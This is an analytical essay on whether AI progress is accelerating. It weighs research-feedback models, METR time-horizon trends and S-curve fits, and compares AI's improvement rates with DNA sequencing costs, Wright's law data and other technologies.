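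### When the feedback outruns the difficulty

Even a tenfold increase in research labor does not imply continuing acceleration. A simple model shows what would. Suppose the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency is

g(A) = c · L^p / A^d

Here L is research labor, including AI's work. p measures how much extra labor speeds up research, and d measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as algorithms improve. The constant c stands for experiment compute and everything else.

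If labor grows at a steady rate n, as it roughly did when companies could add labor only by hiring people, g(A) settles at pn/d. Efficiency then grows exponentially, because the extra labor exactly offsets the increasing difficulty of the problems. AI can change this in several ways.

| What AI does to research labor | Growth of algorithmic efficiency | What a plot would show |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplies it once | Jumps, then drifts back to the old rate | A temporary speed-up |
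| Makes it grow at a faster constant rate | Settles at a higher constant rate | One change of pace |
| Makes it grow in proportion to A^q, where pq is greater than d | Keeps rising | Continuing acceleration |

The last row follows from putting L = A^q into the formula, which gives

g(A) = c · A^(pq − d)

The growth rate rises with A if pq exceeds d, stays constant if they are equal, and falls if pq is smaller. The curve belongs to the λ family that Nagy and colleagues fitted to information technology, with λ = d − pq. If pq exceeds d by 0.15, each doubling of efficiency takes about 10 percent less time than the last, as in the AI 2027 forecast.

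So a doubled rate of progress is consistent with every row of the table, at least for a year or so. But Cotra's argument shows that sustaining the new rate requires ever more help from AI, because the human workforce grows no faster than before and new ideas get harder to find more quickly. If AI tools stopped improving, progress would slow toward its old rate. Cotra writes that a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds, but whether it will compound is in dispute.

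In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) argued from empirical evidence that feedback could overcome diminishing returns once AI had automated AI research. In *Updates from METR report*, which discusses METR's assessment, Davidson (2026) asks whether this feedback is strong enough for progress to accelerate with compute held fixed. This is hard to achieve because p is well below 1 when experiments need compute as well as labor. Davidson considers the assessment strong evidence that full automation of AI research will come sooner, but only moderate evidence that progress will keep accelerating afterward.

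*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted the details of that analysis too. METR also reports that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although researchers described "signs of life". As long as people do those parts, those parts limit the overall pace, and the loop in the last row of the table is not closed.

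Forecasters have nevertheless revised their views substantially. In their November update, Lifland and colleagues calculate that METR's figures imply a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI, five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. This matches 80 percent of a doubling on a logarithmic scale (2^0.8 is 1.74). The 44 percent share from Tadepalli's formula would give a speed-up of about 1.4-fold. Experts remain divided. In a November conversation described by Patel (2026) in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Ege Erdil put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at around 20 percent, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project put it above 50 percent.

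### Kokotajlo's argument about long tasks

Kokotajlo also has an argument for accelerating time horizons that doesn't depend on AI doing research. He imagines an AI that can reliably do anything a professional could do in 10 years, but not what would take 160 years. At a constant doubling time, reaching 160 years would take four more doublings, perhaps two more years. He finds it implausible that such an AI would still lack anything it needs for the longer tasks, so he argues that the horizon must jump to infinity at some point.

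His explanation is that long tasks require few skills that shorter ones don't. A ten-day project needs few skills beyond those needed for a one-day project, whereas a one-hour task may need many that a six-minute task does not. Suppose that doubling the current horizon requires 70 new skills, that each later doubling requires 10 percent fewer than the one before, and that AI gains 20 skills a month. The first doubling takes 3.5 months and the next 3.15. All the doublings together require only 700 skills, so the horizon becomes infinite after 35 months, even though AI gains skills at a constant rate.

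Both parts of the argument have drawn objections. The claim about infinity holds for a horizon defined by comparison with human professionals, but METR's horizon depends only on the AI's own success rate. Kokotajlo concedes that such a horizon could grow forever without becoming infinite. In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues wrote that it was unclear whether any finite horizon would mark the point at which AI could replace a company's programmers, and they added forecasting methods that don't use horizons.

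METR times people using only their successful attempts, which makes very long tasks especially hard to interpret. Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem in about seven years, but many excellent mathematicians had tried and failed, so it isn't a task that mathematicians can do in seven years. An AI that succeeded on half of all such tasks might already be better than any person. AI could therefore reach human level at a finite horizon even if the trend stays exponential.

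The bend could also come from the measure, as an example from chess suggests. If researchers had plotted how long a grandmaster must think to beat the best program, that time would have risen steadily and then become infinite soon after IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997. This could have happened even if the programs' rate of improvement did not change at that point.

Another objection to using this argument as a reason to expect human-level AI sooner is that it doesn't establish when the trend will bend. Someone who believes that AI will reach human level, but that the exponential trend never can, has to conclude only that the trend will bend upward at some date. For a forecaster who had thought a horizon of a month or a year would be enough, accepting the argument adds another stage before human-level AI and should make the forecast later.

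The claim about skills is better as an argument about timing, but it assumes that AI learns skills at a constant rate. AI may learn the skills for long projects more slowly, because examples of such work are rare and each one takes much more computation. If learning slowed by 10 percent per doubling while the number of new skills fell by 10 percent, the doubling time would not change. The record since March 2024 looks more like this case, since horizons have grown from minutes to about a working week without a visible fall in the doubling time. The number of new skills per doubling could still start to fall at lengths that METR has not measured.

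### Progress as a chain of S-curves

The opposite view is that each new method speeds up progress for a while and then runs out. Ge, Bastani and Bastani made this case in February 2026 with METR's own data. Besides the single S-curve whose turning point fell on June 6, 2025, they fitted a model with two parts:

h(t) = γ₁ · b(t) · (1 + γ₂ · r(t))

where h is the time horizon, b is the ability of the basic language model, r is the ability that comes from training it to reason, and γ₁ and γ₂ are constants. Both b and r are S-curves, and r counts only for reasoning models. The fitted turning points were November 21, 2024 for the basic model, shortly after the first reasoning model appeared, and June 6, 2026 for reasoning.

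They multiply the parts because reasoning makes a strong basic model more useful but can do little without one. Their theorem describes what happens when k S-curves multiply together, with turning points at equal intervals α:

f(x) = σ(x − α) · σ(x − 2α) · … · σ(x − kα)

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)). Each factor's growth rate is nearly 1 before its turning point and nearly 0 after it, and the rates add. With three factors, the total growth rate is therefore about 3 at first, then 2 after one turning point, 1 after the next, and 0 after the last. The theorem puts exact bounds on this pattern when α is at least 2: growth is exponential at rate k before time 0, and after the last turning point f stays between a quarter of its ceiling and the ceiling itself.

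Each factor's growth rate only falls, so the product never speeds up on a logarithmic scale, and the theorem can't account for the faster growth since 2024. The fitted model can, because its reasoning factor is 1 + γ₂ · r(t). While r is close to zero, this factor is about 1 and adds no growth. It adds growth as r rises, and this added growth disappears as r levels off. A new method that boosts an existing one can therefore produce a real but temporary acceleration.

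The fit gave this theory little support. The single S-curve's mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential, but Ge and colleagues measured both errors on the horizons themselves, whereas METR had fitted its exponential to the logarithms of the horizons. That favors the S-curve, and the same bias favored the LessWrong contributor's hyperbolic curves. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair, that their models have more constants, and that they tested their models only on the data used to fit them. They say they aimed to show that exponential forecasts are fragile, not to make a rigorous forecast of their own.

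The predictions for specific dates soon failed. The single S-curve capped horizons at about twice GPT-5's, or 4.6 hours, and by November 2026 METR's estimate was almost nine times that limit. The two-part model looked better because it roughly matched METR's original trend until July 2026 and leveled off only after that. But by November 2026 horizons were about two and a half times as long as even that trend implied.

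Scott Alexander replied to the Ge paper in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (sigmoids are S-curves), on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He agrees that every exponential trend must level off eventually, but objects to assuming that it will do so right when the forecast is made. United Nations forecasters kept predicting that falling birth rates would flatten, and energy forecasters kept predicting that growth in solar power would level off, but both trends continued. The first AI model released after the Ge paper's analysis performed well above the paper's curve.

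Alexander uses the airspeed record as an example of chained S-curves. Each of three or four generations of engines, from propellers to ramjets, improved until it reached its limit and the next took over. The record stopped rising at about 3,500 kilometers per hour, when nobody had enough reason to pay for another generation. Engineers who understood ramjets could have predicted the ramjet's limit. Alexander argues that anyone who expects AI to level off should offer a comparable account, with figures for data-center growth and algorithmic progress.

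Without such an account, Alexander recommends Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that a trend will continue for about as long as it has already lasted. Under the usual version, a trend that has lasted t years has a chance of s/(t + s) of ending within the next s years. Dating the current era of AI from 2019 gives t = 7, so the chance that the trend ends within two years is 2/9, or 22 percent.

The estimate from Lindy's law depends on the start date, however. Alexander says that we should count from the last time the trend changed shape. If that was the arrival of reasoning models in September 2024, the chance of another change within two years is about 47 percent. If it was October 2025, as METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests, the chance is above 60 percent. Lindy's law also doesn't predict the direction of the next change, so it doesn't favor either a steady exponential or a new acceleration.

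The way developers adopt new methods gives a more specific reason to expect a slowdown. Popst suggests that AI companies are rapidly expanding methods that are much more expensive to scale, but from a very low starting point. A method that uses 1 percent of a company's training compute can grow 50-fold before it uses half. After that, it can't grow much faster than the company's total. Todd raises the similar possibility that Anthropic brought future progress forward by increasing training compute by an unusual amount for one generation of models. METR's finding that faster compute growth does not explain Anthropic's acceleration counts against Todd's explanation but not Popst's, because a company can shift compute from old methods to new ones without increasing the total any faster.

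## Whether AI is unusual among technologies

Other technologies have improved very fast for a few years and then slowed, so the historical record can show whether AI's recent pace is unusual. AI could be unusual because it improves faster than other technologies, because its growth rate has risen more, because its fast growth has lasted longer, or because it has needed less effort, and the evidence differs for each.

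### Rates on a common scale

Published rates come in different forms that are easy to confuse. Benson and Magee's top rate of 65 percent a year is a logarithmic slope, which means a doubling every 13 months, not the 17 months that an ordinary yearly increase of 65 percent would give. The next table converts all the rates to yearly multiples and doubling times. For costs, the doubling time is the time the cost takes to halve.

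| Series | What it measures | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electric motors | Performance | 1.03 times | 22 years |
| Typical unit cost, 53 technologies | Cost | 1.07 times | 10 years |
| Transistors per chip | Performance | 1.4 times | 2 years |
| Optical communication, 1988–2002 | Performance per dollar | 1.9 times | 13 months |
| DNA sequencing, 2001–2011 | Cost | 2.5 times | 9 months |
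| DNA sequencing, 2007–2009 | Cost | 10 times | 3.6 months |
| AI chips, since 2023 | Performance per dollar | 1.5 times | 21 months |
| Algorithmic efficiency, 2012–2023 | Compute for a fixed performance | 2.8 times | 8 months |
| Price of a fixed AI benchmark score | Cost | 5–10 times | 3.6–5.2 months |
| Training of leading language models | Spending | 3.5 times | 6.6 months |
| Training compute, since 2010 | Size of training runs | 4.5 times | 5.5 months |
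| Time horizon, before 2024 | Task length | 3 times | 7.6 months |
| Time horizon, March 2024 to November 2026 | Task length | 10 times | 3.6 months |

Two rows are comparable only if they measure the same kind of thing over periods of similar length. Higher spending accounts for about three quarters of the growth in training compute, so that row should be compared with spending in other investment booms. Algorithmic efficiency resembles a cost curve because it measures the resources needed for a fixed job. Time horizons have no historical counterpart, since nobody recorded the length of the tasks that earlier machines, such as lathes and calculators, could complete unaided.

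The best like-for-like comparison is between the cost of DNA sequencing and the cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance. The sequencing figures include the cost of the machines, so the AI figure has to include the cost of the chips. In one of the estimates that Epoch AI compares, the performance per dollar of graphics processors doubles every 2.3 years, or grows 1.35-fold a year. Combined with the 2.8-fold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency, this means that training cost falls 3.8-fold a year. With Gundlach and colleagues' lower efficiency estimate of 2.1-fold, it falls 2.8-fold a year.

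Sequencing costs fell 2.5-fold a year over a similar period. AI has probably improved somewhat faster than the fastest older technology in the collections, but the confidence interval for algorithmic efficiency includes an equal rate of improvement.

### A claim that AI far outpaces ordinary technology

O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues write in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) that AI is growing exponentially at a pace "far exceeding the pace of traditional technological advancement." As evidence, they compare the doubling times of 12 AI metrics with the two-year doubling time of Moore's law. Nine of the 12 double in less than two years, though the 95 percent confidence intervals for two of those nine extend past two years.

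Only three of the 12 metrics measure performance:

- the smallest model that scores above 60 percent on a general-knowledge test, whose size halved every 3.3 months
- the length of task that AI completes at 80 percent reliability, which doubled every 6.8 months
- the energy efficiency of AI hardware, which doubled every 22.7 months, about as fast as Moore's law

The other nine count inputs or activity, such as training compute, private investment, new companies and patents. Moore's law is the wrong comparison for these, because investment can grow quickly from a small base whether or not the technology improves. The total computing power of Nvidia's installed chips doubled every 9.8 months, and it is better compared with the cumulative production of an older technology. In the data of Lafond and colleagues, the cumulative production of laser diodes doubled about every 10 months.

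The 3.3-month figure comes from five models released over two years, and its confidence interval runs from 2.5 to 5.1 months. DNA sequencing costs halved every 3.6 months for two years, so even this pace has a precedent.

The selection of metrics also favors fast, steady growth. O'Neill and colleagues began with 298 variables, kept the 158 that were growing and that an exponential fit reasonably well, and picked 12 of those as representative. The performance measures do support the narrower claim that some aspects of AI have improved faster than almost all older technologies. Because every doubling time comes from fitting a single exponential, the paper offers no evidence about acceleration.

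### DNA sequencing after 2007

The US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) has tracked the cost of DNA sequencing at the laboratories it funds since 2001. The next table divides the cost data in Wetterstrand and LoTempio's *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve* into four periods.

| Period | Cost per genome | Fall | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2001 – October 2007 | $95 million to $7.1 million | 13-fold | 20 months |
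| October 2007 – October 2009 | $7.1 million to $70,000 | 102-fold | 3.6 months |
| October 2009 – October 2011 | $70,000 to $7,700 | 9-fold | 7.5 months |
| October 2011 – May 2022 | $7,700 to $560 | 14-fold | 2.8 years |

Part of the steep fall in sequencing cost comes from a change of machines. The figures up to October 2007 are for Sanger sequencing, the older chemical method, and those from January 2008 are for second-generation machines. The cost fell 2.3-fold between those two reports. But the new machines also improved very quickly, with the cost halving every 4.2 months between April 2008 and October 2009.

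The measured rate of progress also depends on the unit. The cost of reading a million letters of DNA fell 509-fold between October 2007 and October 2009, halving every 2.7 months. The cost per genome fell less because the new machines read shorter fragments, so laboratories needed to read each genome about 30 times instead of six.

Both figures understate the cost of a whole project. According to NHGRI's *Cost Categories*, they leave out technology development, quality control and most of the data analysis. If those costs fell more slowly than the cost of sequencing, so did the cost of a whole project.

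Physics Today reported in 2010 that the cost of DNA sequencing seemed to be dropping "by an order of magnitude a year" and that a speaker predicted the $1,000 genome within a couple of years. A tenfold yearly fall from NHGRI's October 2010 figure of $29,092 would have reached $1,000 by spring 2012. The cost was actually $5,901 in April 2012 and first fell below $1,000 in November 2019.

A forecaster in October 2009 could have fitted a straight line and a quadratic to the logarithms of the nine autumn costs since 2001. The quadratic fits significantly better, with a p-value of about 0.02 if the errors are independent, so the test would have supported the optimists. The table shows what each curve predicted.

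| Date | Straight line | Quadratic | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2011 | $62,000 | $1,700 | $7,743 |
| October 2014 | $5,500 | $0.63 | $5,731 |
| May 2022 | $12 | Far below one cent | $562 |

The straight line came close in 2014 partly by luck, since it was eight times too high in 2011 and almost 50 times too low in 2022. The quadratic did much worse because it extrapolated a burst of progress from one new generation of machines as a continuing acceleration. Sequencing is only one case, but it is the closest precedent for AI's recent speed, and its fastest phase lasted about two years.

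### How large the acceleration is

Time horizons have no historical counterpart, but changes in their growth rate can be compared with changes in the growth rates of older technologies, because the ratio of two growth rates has no unit. The next table shows how much growth sped up in several series.

| Series | Doubling time before | Doubling time after | Rise in growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing per dollar, around 1945 | More than a century | 1.5 years | About 75 times |
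| DNA sequencing per dollar, 2007 | 20 months | 3.6 months | 5.4 times |
| AI training compute, around 2010 | 21 months | 5.5 months | 3.8 times |
| Books produced in Western Europe, after the printing press | 104 years | 43 years | 2.4 times |
| AI time horizons, around 2024 | 7.1 months | 3.5 months | 2.0 times |

The speed-up in time horizons is the smallest of the five. If METR is right that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, the two speed-ups together would multiply the growth rate by almost four, which is still less than the increase for DNA sequencing. The older examples show that a doubled growth rate has precedents, but not how common such changes are, since they are in the table because historians and engineers noticed that they accelerated.

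Even in early computing, the most striking case, the growth rate did not rise smoothly. Progress jumped around 1945, slowed between 1955 and 1985, and then sped up again.

### How long the fast growth has lasted

AI's fast growth has not yet lasted unusually long for a technology. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years for half a century. By comparison, AI training compute has grown at roughly its present rate since 2010, the record for algorithmic efficiency covers about a decade, and time horizons have doubled every three and a half months for less than three years.

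AI's youth also makes its speed hard to compare with that of other technologies, because many technologies improve fastest when they are new. One reason follows from Wright's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Suppose a factory makes the same number of units every year, and each doubling cuts the cost by a third. The first cut takes one year, because cumulative production doubles in the second year. The fourth takes eight years, because cumulative production has to grow from eight years' worth to sixteen.

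Solar panel costs also fell faster early on. According to Farmer and Lafond, a watt of solar capacity cost about $1,910 in 1956 and $0.82 in 2013, both in 2013 dollars, and the cost has fallen by about 10 percent a year since 1980. These figures imply a cost of roughly $27 in 1980, so the cost halved about every 3.9 years before 1980 and every 6.6 years afterward. The early rate is uncertain because solar panels had hardly any buyers in 1956.

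A fair test would compare AI's first decade with the first decade of other technologies, but the existing datasets rarely go back far enough. Lafond and colleagues generally had no record of a technology's early production, so they estimated it by dividing the first known year's output by the yearly growth rate. Comparing AI's early years with the later years of other technologies probably makes AI look more exceptional than it is.

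### Progress per doubling of effort

Wright's law can also be used to adjust for effort. Its exponent w, roughly the rate of cost decline divided by the growth rate of cumulative production, determines how much costs fall with each doubling of cumulative production. A technology whose production grows quickly can therefore improve very fast over time while making ordinary gains per doubling.

The next table applies this to AI, using algorithmic efficiency as the gain and training compute as the effort. The figures for other technologies come from Lafond and colleagues, who estimated w directly, so their values of w differ slightly from the ratio of the two slopes.

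| Technology | Yearly improvement (slope) | Yearly growth of effort (slope) | Exponent w | Cost cut per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wind turbines | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.07 | 5% |
| Laser diodes | 0.29 | 0.82 | 0.27 | 17% |
| Solar panels | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.38 | 23% |
| Memory chips (DRAM) | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 38% |
| Transistors | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.85 | 44% |
| AI algorithms | 1.03 | 1.50 | 0.69 | 38% |

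The median exponent among the 51 technologies is about 0.6. AI algorithms have improved more than twice as fast per year as memory chips, but each doubling of effort has produced roughly the same gain in both. AI stands out for how quickly effort has grown, since no technology in the collection increased its cumulative production as fast as AI developers have increased training compute.

This calculation is rough, because the confidence interval for algorithmic efficiency, 1.8 to 5.3 times a year, corresponds to exponents from 0.4 to 1.1. It also assumes that the field's total training compute grows at the same rate as the compute of a typical notable model. Causation can also run in the other direction. Lafond and colleagues point out that a lower price can raise demand and therefore production, and better algorithms may likewise make larger training runs worth paying for.

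DNA sequencing shows that the wrong measure of effort can be very misleading. The institute's sequencing budget was about $124 million in 2007 and $111 million in 2009, while the cost per genome fell a hundredfold. With a constant budget, output rises in proportion as the cost falls, so if the cost falls steadily, Wright's exponent will be about 1, whatever caused the improvement. Measured in money, the institute's effort hardly changed, although this leaves out what the machine makers spent on research. By this measure, sequencing in 2007–2009 was more unusual than AI, whose developers have increased training budgets 3.5-fold a year.

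Douglas and Verstyuk adjust for both computing power and people. In their model, research output is

Y = A · K^0.2 · L^0.8

where K is computing power, L is the number of researchers and A is their productivity. They did not fit the exponent of 0.2 to AI data. It is the share of output that research organizations do not pay to their staff.

Computing power in general doubles about every two years, which alone would double output only every ten years in this formula. AI papers and patents have grown at that pace, but the benchmark index has doubled every 2.5 to 3 years. Douglas and Verstyuk note that Nvidia's revenue rose from 3 percent of US investment in computer equipment in 2010 to 18 percent in 2022, a sign that the computing power devoted to AI has grown faster than computing power in general. If K doubled every six months, as training compute has, output would double every 2.5 years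 even with no growth in the number of researchers. Faster growth in inputs could therefore explain the index's growth without any rise in productivity.

Some evidence suggests that research effort does not determine how fast a technology improves. In *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, the number of patents in a field, a proxy for effort, explains only about 2 percent of the variation in predicted improvement rates. However, the method partly adjusts for field size, which makes a weak relationship more likely. The paper also compares different fields, while Wright's law describes one technology over time.

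### Improvement rates predicted from patents

*Quantifying the progress of artificial intelligence subdomains using the patent citation network* (Rezazadegan, Sharifzadeh and Magee, 2024) predicts improvement rates for parts of AI. It uses nearly 20,000 US AI patents granted up to September 2020 and applies much the same centrality method that produced the predictions for 1,757 technologies.

| AI subfield | Predicted slope | Growth per year | Doubling time |
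|---|---|---|---|
| Natural language generation | 1.96 | 7.1 times | 4.2 months |
| Predictive analytics | 1.38 | 4.0 times | 6 months |
| Rule-based machine learning | 0.92 | 2.5 times | 9 months |
| Robotics | 0.59 | 1.8 times | 14 months |
| Computer vision | 0.47 | 1.6 times | 18 months |
| Brain–computer interfaces | 0.10 | 1.1 times | 7 years |

AI as a whole had a higher predicted rate of improvement than the measured rate of any of the 30 technologies except optical communication. But with a slope of 1.96, AI's fastest subfield would rank fifth among the 1,757 technologies with patent-based predictions, behind network management and similar software, so it is not exceptional for software. This ranking is inexact because the two sets of predictions use slightly different versions of the method.

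These numbers are weak evidence about how fast AI is actually improving. Progress since 2020 has come overwhelmingly from deep learning, yet its predicted rate is below average for an AI technique, while rule-based machine learning ranks first. Rezazadegan and colleagues acknowledge that patents lag behind the technology and miss work that developers publish openly, and that there is no agreed measure of AI performance to check the predictions against. The method also assigns each subfield a constant rate, so it cannot detect acceleration.

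### The bias from choosing AI

People compare AI with other technologies because its progress looks spectacular, and this biases the comparison. If every technology has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a burst as fast as AI's in a given decade, the chance that at least one of 1,757 technologies will have such a burst is 83 percent. Picking out that technology afterward and calculating that its progress was a one-in-a-thousand event therefore shows very little.

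AI should therefore be compared with the fastest older technologies, not the typical one. These include DNA sequencing, even though it too attracts attention because it is extreme. Likewise, the best two or three years of AI progress should be compared with the best two or three years of each older technology, not with its average over several decades.

Data collected after the choice avoid the bias. METR introduced time horizons in March 2025, and the doubling time of these horizons averaged 3.7 months from August 2025 to November 2026. If METR had chosen the metric during a chance period of fast growth, growth would probably have slowed since then. AI's fast progress is therefore real, but these data don't show that such progress is rare among technologies.

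### One test for old and new technologies

Nagy and colleagues tested long records of information technology, Farmer and Lafond tested cost series, and Epoch AI tested measures of AI ability. None of them ran one test across AI and the historical collections. Such a test could work as follows:

1. Choose the series by a fixed rule before looking at their shape, and include technologies that stalled. For AI, use costs for a fixed job, such as the price of reaching a given benchmark score.
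2. Prepare every series in the same way, with the same time steps and the same treatment of records.
3. Forecast each series from every possible past date, and divide each error by the size that Farmer and Lafond's formula predicts.
4. Find the largest upward departure in each technology and see where AI's ranks.
5. Repeat the test with cumulative effort in place of time.

Even if AI ranked first in a comparison with about 90 older technologies, chance would produce that ranking about once in 91 tries, before accounting for the bias in choosing AI.

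Published figures are enough to do a rough version of the third step for two series. Each forecast extends the average growth of about five earlier years. The typical size of a yearly shock, K, comes from Farmer and Lafond's relation between speed and noise.

| | DNA sequencing | AI time horizons |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier period | 2002 – October 2007 | February 2019 – March 2024 |
| Forecast period | To October 2009 | To November 2026 |
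| Forecast gain | 2.4-fold | 12-fold |
| Actual gain | 102-fold | 600-fold |
| Typical shock K | 0.35 | 0.74 |
| Error, as a multiple of the typical error | 5.5 | 2.1 |

A forecast error has to reach 2.8 times the typical size to be significant at the 5 percent level. DNA sequencing clearly left its earlier trend, but AI time horizons did not. The result for AI depends heavily on K, because fast-improving technologies are usually noisy and the formula assumes that AI is too. If K were below about 0.56, the acceleration in time horizons would be significant. The March 2024 starting point instead makes the later growth look more exceptional, because it follows a year in which the longest horizon hardly grew, which lowers the forecast.
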